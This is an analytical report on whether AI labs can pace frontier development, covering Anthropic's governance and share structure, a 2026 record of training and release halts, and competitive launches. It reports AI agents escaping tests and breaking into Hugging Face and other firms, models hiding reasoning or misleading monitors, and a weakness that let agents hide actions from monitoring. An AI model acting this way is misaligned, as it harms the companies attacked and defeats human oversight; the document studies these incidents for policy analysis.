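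Shareholders may be able to get rid of the trust. Fortune reported in June, before Anthropic went public, that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. Loops found no such power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, so outsiders couldn't tell how large the majority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has never publicly shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

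Some of the suspicion may be unwarranted. Another clause lets large, long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* initially interpreted this as a loophole, but someone independent then explained that the clause was normal in Delaware and would matter only if the trust broke its own rules. The paper presents this explanation as welcome but unverified.

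A supermajority is hard to reach, at least compared with OpenAI in 2023, where investors had no vote on the board's decision and still got the outcome they wanted. The legal terms of Anthropic's trust would protect a decision to slow down only if enough of the company's staff stayed to carry it out.

### What the share listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus describes five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026) explains in detail in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

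| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust does not elect | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
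| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The founders have far more votes than their share of the company would give them. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their Class A holdings, which add up to about 1.7 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company by Lichtenberg's figures. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this stake. Together they would then own about 2% of Anthropic and still control 50.1% of the general vote.

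Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. So if the founders were split over electing a director who wanted to slow down, public investors, who normally cannot outvote them, would decide. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

As long as the founders are united, investors cannot vote out the directors the founders choose, whether for being too cautious or too reckless. That leaves the trust as the main check on the founders, but thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. If that is right, the people who run the company and build its models are the ones best placed to block a slowdown that the trust wanted.

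The trust should gain influence as the founders leave, since its share does not expire. At that point the board will also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, an arrangement that companies once commonly used to hinder hostile takeovers, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. For now, Anthropic has used an exemption for companies controlled by one shareholder to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official.

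### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic told prospective investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit. It also warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company said it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and could not guarantee that it would judge correctly. Investors who read these disclosures would have known that Anthropic might delay a release.

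In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns that if AI models built their successors, new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. However, companies that sell shares commonly disclose long lists of risks, and this warning does not commit Anthropic to wait if that happens.

Thezvi thinks the prospectus supports the opposite conclusion. He reads it as showing that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it, and that it will pace its work only if the whole industry does. The last claim is slightly too strong, because Anthropic did postpone a pretraining run without waiting for others. But investors who bought shares because of that plan will expect the company to carry it out.

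Anthropic's contracts may restrict it more than its shareholders' votes do. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that the company had agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and could not cancel most of these deals. Spread evenly, that would be $45 billion to $64 billion a year. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover two or three years of these payments without any revenue.

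Anthropic could therefore afford a pause of a few months. It would keep selling its existing models, and it could use the idle chips for safety research or to serve customers. A long pause would be much riskier financially, because if rivals' models overtook its own, it would lose customers while its costs stayed the same.

Investors can also react before a lab has slowed. Stock markets around the world dipped on the Monday after four leading American AI companies endorsed a possible pause in September, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026). A lower share price makes raising money more expensive and leaves employees poorer, though it doesn't remove a founder from office.

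### Staff as a brake

In 2023, OpenAI's employees got their chief executive reinstated when nearly all of them threatened to leave. No lab's staff has yet used the same threat to stop a training run. That would be harder to organise because employees disagree about the danger and a pause might reduce the value of their shares.

The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* launched in July 2026 with more than 1,100 signatories. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a fifth of its 5,300 employees. Amodei published an essay with almost the same title two months later, so the letter may have encouraged him, though he pointed to the July attack on Hugging Face.

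Some employees object by leaving. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this put at risk shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After an outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares and released them from such agreements. A public resignation, such as Coxon's from Anthropic, can give outsiders information they could not otherwise get, but it also removes a critic from the company, and the colleagues who remain are likely to be more comfortable with its pace.

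Resignations can even speed up the race. A group of worried employees left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which became another frontier lab. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team usually makes disaster more likely. Amodei would answer with his "race to the top" argument, that a lab can push its competitors to adopt better safety practices by adopting them first.

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some of the models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some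 insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Mills doesn't name any of these sources, so readers can't check what the sources had seen or whether they work on safety. Two dozen people would be fewer than one in 200 of Anthropic's staff alone, and "many employees" could mean almost any number. But there are many sources for a report of this kind, and employees who spoke openly could lose their jobs.

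In the replies Mills reports, the companies do not dispute the account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. It pointed to the delay in pretraining and said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", which leaves the decision with the company.

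Anthropic's first point is relevant to another proposal Mills describes, which is to keep the most advanced models inside the labs and sell only limited products based on them. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but the labs would still use the models internally, and fewer outsiders could see what the models can do. To slow capability progress, as some employees want, labs would need to stop training or restrict internal deployment, and only the most worried of Mills's sources wanted to go that far.

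These disagreements may help governments make decisions even if they don't change what the companies do. After the article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Employees who took up Casar's invitation would have to give their names and describe particular models and tests, which would also let the companies respond in detail.

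## Training runs and releases that labs held back

In 2026 four labs reported about a dozen occasions on which they had stopped some of their work or withheld a model. Anthropic's later statement that it might hold back at its own expense can be judged against this record, though most of the details come from the labs, which chose what to announce and when.

The two best-known earlier cases were delayed releases. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages until November. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but kept it from the public until March 2023, saying it did not want to set off a race. A race began anyway after OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that period.

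### The cases of 2026

The table shows how things stood at the start of December.

| Date | Company | What stopped | What went on | Trigger | Length | Resumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Access for selected organisations | The model's skill at finding security flaws | February to June, by Amodei's account | Yes |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI | Internal deployment of a long-horizon model | Work on the model and its safeguards | Unwanted behaviour during internal use | Unclear | Yes, some weeks before 20 July |
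| July to August | OpenAI | RL on the latest models meant for deployment | Research that met new security rules | Hugging Face incident; signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks | Yes |
| August | OpenAI | The largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | The same | Until 28 August | Yes |
| August | Anthropic | RL in riskier environments | Other training | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Several weeks | Apparently |
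| By September | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Security and safety work | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later models | Risk of unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended | OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra |
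| 30 September | Google | General access to Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted access | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Due in January |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Weak filters against misuse | Until the filters improve | No |
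| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve its successors | Safety and security work | Risk of recursive self-improvement | 14 days per model | A standing rule |

### After the July incident

OpenAI disclosed its first halt of the year after the halt had ended. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, describes a model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While a limited group of staff were using the model, it behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. The company cut off access, added new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access.

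This is one of the few reported cases of a lab restricting internal deployment. The halt probably had little effect on OpenAI's pace, since few people had access before it. OpenAI did not say how long it lasted.

In July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy.

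When OpenAI described this on 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. Ten days later, it restarted its large RL run for future versions of Astra, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the incident, and the evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted its measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. The dates suggest that the incident was the more important reason, because OpenAI stopped models from running code straight after it but did not decide until 7 August that Astra might be Critical. The evidence about Astra may better explain the longer delay to the large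 run. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the incident started a wider shift in how the labs thought about scaling safely.

On 30 July, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause applied to the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, so Anthropic could continue other kinds of training.

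### How OpenAI's September pause ended

OpenAI's broadest halt began on 20 September, when it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. On 23 October the company said that training had resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had restarted "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" (inference means running a trained model).

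Both the date and the case for restarting come from OpenAI's own account. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

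Since its pause, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without internet access, and it intends to do so until it thinks its safeguards are good enough, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. This restriction could easily matter more than the 11 lost days, because it may continue to slow research that needs models to practise on live websites.

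There is less evidence from outside OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. Nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed that the September repairs were good enough to justify restarting.

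OpenAI also announced the restart 22 days after it happened, so to the public the pause seemed to last three times as long as it did. A rival that slowed down in mid-October to match OpenAI would have been matching a pause that was already over. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that such lags make pacing harder to sustain. OpenAI had no agreement with its rivals and broke no promise by restarting, but a shared slowdown would need much faster disclosure.

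### Models kept from customers

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Defenders could use it to repair software before attackers had anything comparable. This was a good reason to delay a wider release, but the delay did not slow the development of the capability.

OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capabilities against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. By the end of November it had rated a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for its ability to contribute to AI's self-improvement, Diario TI reports. OpenAI had therefore withheld one version while developing the next.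 Developing a better-behaved successor may have been a sensible way to fix the problem, but it means the cancelled release is not evidence that research slowed.

There is less public information about Meta and Google. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Meta had disclosed on 5 August that Muse broke into another company's systems during a test, but it is unclear whether this caused the delay.

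Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Twelve days earlier, Google had disclosed that a Gemini model broke into three companies in May. This may have made Google more careful, but Argon is the weakest case in the table because companies also restrict launches for commercial reasons, such as having too few chips to serve everyone at once.

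### What Anthropic did in November

Anthropic's steps of 30 November went further than the earlier cases because they covered pretraining, releases and internal deployment together. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists them in detail and notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments.

Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve alignment and make the weights harder to steal. Amodei said no security incident or particular concern had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and Anthropic can use what it learns in the postponed run.

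If the delay lasts exactly six weeks and ends in January, Anthropic must have planned to start on 20 November or later, so at most ten days of the delay had passed when Amodei announced it. If the delay is longer, more of it may have passed by then, but most of the evidence for it will still come in January, when outsiders may learn whether Anthropic started on time, waited longer or changed its plans.

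Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. The aim is to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Parekh writes that the company must improve its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests, before releases resume. Anthropic set no date and will judge for itself when the filters are good enough.

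The hold began only three weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so a short hold might not have delayed a launch. But Mills's sources said the company already had much more powerful unreleased models. If some of these were ready to sell, the hold would have delayed their release from the first day. Either way, the word "general" allows Anthropic to give a new model to selected partners, as it did with Mythos Preview.

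The last step limits internal deployment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though staff can still use it for safety and security research. They can presumably keep using older models for capability research, since the rule applies only to the new one.

To apply this rule, Anthropic must decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. The second decision is often hard. For example, training a model to follow long instructions more reliably makes it safer but also better at engineering. A strict lab would treat such work as capability research and delay it, while a lab in a hurry could call it alignment and start immediately.

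### Is 14 days trivial?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the waiting period is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay this by only 84 days. He considers this estimate generous because the real number of generations may be far smaller, and because it assumes that research makes no progress during each wait.

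The second assumption makes a large difference. If Anthropic keeps using the older model during the wait, it loses only the extra speed of the new one. Suppose research goes *x* times as fast with the new model as with the old. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take 14/*x* days with the new one, so the wait delays research by 14(1 − 1/*x*) days.

| Speed with the new model, compared with the old | Delay per generation | Delay over six generations |
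|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.8 days | 17 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 42 days |
| 5 times | 11.2 days | 67 days |

Häggström's 84 days is therefore an upper limit on the total delay over six generations. If each new model speeds up research only a little, the true delay is much shorter. Some of the wait might also overlap with tests Anthropic would have run anyway before giving the model to its researchers.

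The best argument for the rule follows from the same formula: the rule matters more as the danger increases. Suppose a new model works five times as fast as its predecessor and could produce its own successor in 30 days. The wait would stretch that to about 41 days, an increase of more than a third. A fixed wait thus has little effect on today's research but could noticeably slow a runaway process, if the company still obeyed the rule.

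Häggström's calculation also leaves out safety researchers' access to the strongest model during the two weeks before their colleagues in capability research can use it. If they find a serious problem in that time, Anthropic can wait longer before using the model to develop its successors, though the rule does not require this. Two weeks may also be too short to find a flaw that appears only in long tasks. OpenAI's long-horizon model passed its tests but misbehaved later, when staff were using it.

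Amodei acknowledges that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants governments to require. Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that his competitors will too. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position that the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against and that thezvi and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have defended.

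The disagreement is largely about whether Anthropic is on that course. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That belief makes it reasonable to weigh a delay against the danger that a less careful company would take the lead, but anyone who shares Häggström's view has less reason to care which company gets there first, because the outcome would be about as bad. A unilateral stop would still give the world only limited extra time if Anthropic's rivals carried on, unless it persuaded them or a government to act.

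### Is six weeks substantial?

Amodei makes a stronger claim for the pretraining delay, calling six weeks "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading US labs, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, about a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one, or about a ninth of a 12-month lead.

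The delay also holds back more progress when models are improving faster. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as a year earlier, as METR estimated, stopping all work for six weeks would lose as much progress as about 12 weeks of work produced in 2025. The actual loss is smaller because pretraining is only one part of the work and smaller-scale research continues.

These comparisons are good evidence that the delay is a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but weaker evidence that it slows AI, because a rival close behind will soon reach the same capability.

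Amodei and Häggström can therefore both be right about the size of these measures, because Amodei is thinking of the cost to a company and Häggström of the time left to prevent a catastrophe. Time is the better standard for judging whether labs can slow AI. Häggström's calculation covers only the 14-day wait he criticizes, but by his standard the six-week delay is worth more, at least for the next generation of models.

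### Most halts followed an incident

In seven of the cases in the table, labs stopped training or internal deployment. Five of those came after a model had misbehaved, and the exceptions are Anthropic's pretraining delay and its 14-day wait. The pattern is less clear for releases. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was concerned about how the model might behave, while Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because people might misuse it.

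Labs mostly act after something goes wrong, as nuclear utilities did when they founded their inspection body after an accident. An incident gives executives a reason to halt that staff and investors can understand. It also changes their incentives, because a lab that kept training in an insecure environment could face lawsuits, investigations and more break-ins. Some of these halts are closer to an airline grounding faulty planes than to a deliberate slowing of AI. OpenAI, for example, had to fix the security flaws in its systems whether or not it wanted to slow down.

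Labs that wait for incidents before acting also depend on noticing them. Anthropic learned of its three break-ins only by going back over old test runs. Google disclosed its cases about four months after they happened, following an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5. A more capable model might hide such actions better, leaving the lab with no incident to react to.

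Every completed halt of known length lasted days or weeks. OpenAI's two general pauses in RL totalled 25 days. If both covered the same sort of training, that training was stopped for about a third of the time between 21 July, when OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident, and 1 October. This was more than symbolic, but much shorter than the seven months for which biologists stopped recombinant DNA research, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses.

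### Staff and computing power moved to safety work

A lab can slow capability research without halting it by moving people and chips to other work. During its summer pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards and security, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security targets before returning to its old work.

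These targets made the transfers more credible than a promise to spend more on safety, because they tied the staff's return to results instead of a date. But Anthropic set the targets and decided when a team had met them. Moving product engineers also delays features more than it delays new models. Moving pretraining researchers is more likely to have slowed capability progress, though how much depends on how many moved and for how long.

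In November, Anthropic was reassigning more than 100 of the staff who make its models stronger, including several of its most senior capability leaders. It had already moved dozens of others from RL, pretraining and inference. A hundred people are about 2% of its 5,300 employees, but few employees know how to design a frontier training run. Anthropic also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Its models found many of those problems, which illustrates one of Amodei's reasons for not stopping, that capable AI can also help with safety.

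*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also devoted more computing power to understanding how its models reason and introduced a system that monitors what they do during training and tests. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

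This monitoring requires additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, a lab that uses it can do about a sixth less of the monitored work, which over a year equals the loss from a two-month halt. The figure does not apply to all of OpenAI's computing, and the company can buy more chips to make up the difference. Still, a permanent overhead of this kind could slow research more than a well-publicized pause.

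### What holding back cost

OpenAI says that its new security standards led to "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead "at many points". None of these statements includes an amount of money or the length of a particular model's delay.

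The companies have reasons to exaggerate how much pauses set them back. OpenAI describes its competitive setback in an essay calling for shared standards that would bind its rivals, and a larger setback strengthens that argument. In August, Altman had been more reassuring to customers, saying that "we still expect to ship great models soon; this impacts further out releases", as quoted in The Rundown AI's *Pacing comes to the AI frontier* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 16 days after it disclosed the two-week pause. The essay and Altman's statement are compatible if the pause delayed later models, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing when OpenAI had planned to finish them.

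Anthropic's investors did not seem to mind its delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, to $106.45, after falling below their offering price of $83 the week before. One day's trading cannot isolate the effect of the delay, but it gives little support to the idea that shareholders will penalize a lab for waiting six weeks. Stock markets had dipped in September, however, after four AI companies endorsed a possible pause. Investors may have feared the large effects of an industry-wide pause but expected a six-week delay at one company to change very little.

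## Releases that labs hurried under competition

A claim that competition made a launch less safe needs evidence that a rival's move made the lab speed up and that safety work suffered as a result. Many reports establish only one of these. The best evidence of why a lab hurried is an internal memo or email, followed by a named witness and then unnamed sources. Timing alone is the weakest evidence, because labs launch models so often that almost any launch comes soon after a rival's.

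### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had kept its own chatbots from the public, partly because they made false and offensive statements. Within weeks of the release, Google's managers declared a "code red", the New York Times reported. In January 2023 the Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms and said it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take.

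Google's public release of its chatbot, Bard, on 21 March is the best-documented case, because internal documents record both the pressure to hurry and the objections. Bloomberg reported in April that employees had pleaded with the company not to launch Bard, and that one had warned its scuba diving advice would probably lead to serious injury or death. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led the group that reviewed Google's AI products, had overruled members of her team who judged Bard unready. She replied that she had added risks to their assessment and passed it to senior executives, who approved a limited experiment. Even by her account, Google released Bard despite the objections of people who wanted to wait.

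Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google. In an internal email reported by the Times, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. The email is good evidence of Schillace's attitude, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft skipped any tests.

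Bing's chatbot soon began threatening users, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. Fixing problems after release worked well enough here because the chatbot could do little damage. It would work much worse for a model that can break into other companies' systems.

### OpenAI's shorter tests

OpenAI gave testers about six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, in May 2024, its safety team had to fit the tests for catastrophic risks into one week, according to the Washington Post. One unnamed source said OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team, also unnamed, said a week was enough to finish the tests but conceded that the schedule was "squeezed". OpenAI denied cutting corners.

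OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives had wanted to launch before Google. Its sources also said that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. If they were right, longer testing might have revealed the problem and delayed the release.

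In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that some testers now had only days to examine new models. Some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released that month. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that automation had made testing more efficient. This is plausible for tests that a computer can run and score, but less plausible for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

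The evaluator METR said publicly that it had examined o3 in a relatively short time, which is evidence of a short schedule but not of its cause. The Financial Times' sources blamed competition in general and did not point to a particular rival's launch.

### The "code red" of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to improve ChatGPT and postpone work on advertising, shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Verge, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had planned the launch for later in the month. The Wall Street Journal, also citing unnamed sources, reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

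Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the "code red" had helped with the release but was not the reason for its date, since the model had been in development for many months. Both accounts could be true, because a company can work on a model for months and still launch it two weeks early. The memo is strong evidence that a rival changed OpenAI's priorities, but weaker evidence about safety, because the employees reportedly wanted to make the model better rather than safer.

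| Launch | Best evidence that a rival caused the hurry | Did safety work suffer? |
|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Internal email; chief executive's public remarks | Unclear |
| Bard, March 2023 | Internal presentation | Probably: managers overruled reviewers |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Unnamed sources | Probably: tests squeezed into a week |
| o3, April 2025 | Unnamed sources, who named no single rival | Disputed: less time, but more automation |
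| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Internal memo for the priorities, unnamed sources for the date | Unclear |

### Launches after the September statements

After Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the idea. Four days later, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that none of them had named a model they would delay as a result. OpenAI named one on 28 September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google launched 12 models between 22 September and 18 November, counting Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 separately although they share one underlying model.

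| Date in 2026 | Lab | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | General |
| Late September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General |
| A few weeks after 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | General |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted at first |
| Shortly before 15 October | Meta | A closed model | Unclear |
| 15 October | Meta | Muse Spark Open | Weights free to download |
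| By 10 November | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | General |
| By 10 November | xAI | Grok 4.7 | Unclear |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable general, Mythos restricted |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Paying users, after a preview on 28 October |
| November, by the 18th | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Unclear |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Paying users |
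| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | Paying users |

The most certain dates come from the companies themselves, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and its *Announcements*, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and two posts by Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) also dates Hydrogen to that month. Press reports date some of the other releases less precisely. For example, Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* places GPT-6.1 Sol at OpenAI's developer conference, a few weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Grok 4.7 is the least certain entry, because xAI may have released it before the September statements.

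Meta offers a rough comparison, since Zuckerberg had suggested that the industry did not need to slow down. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports the launch of Muse Spark Open, and TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı* adds that Meta had released a closed model only days earlier. Meta therefore launched two models in about the time that OpenAI launched three, Google four and Anthropic five. The numbers are too small to prove much, but the labs that endorsed a slower pace clearly kept launching models.

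### Did competition override the statements?

Pricing is the strongest sign of competition. On 9 November Anthropic cut Fable's price from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and charged $40 per million output tokens. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* points out that this made Fable cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later OpenAI charged the same two prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose predecessor had cost $10 and $50. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already comparing Astra with Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. OpenAI was evidently watching its rival closely, but it could match prices and publish comparisons without cutting any safety tests.

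The launch dates also suggest that the timing was not a coincidence. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released Carbon on 10 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If three labs each launched a major model every ten weeks on independent dates, the chance of all three launches falling within eight days would be 3 × (8/70)², or about 4%. The true chance is higher because Google launches more often than that, and because searching a year of dates gives many chances to find a cluster.

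Labs also launched models close together before the statements. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A lab can also finish a model and hold it until a rival launches one, in which case it chooses the date because of competition but doesn't shorten any test.

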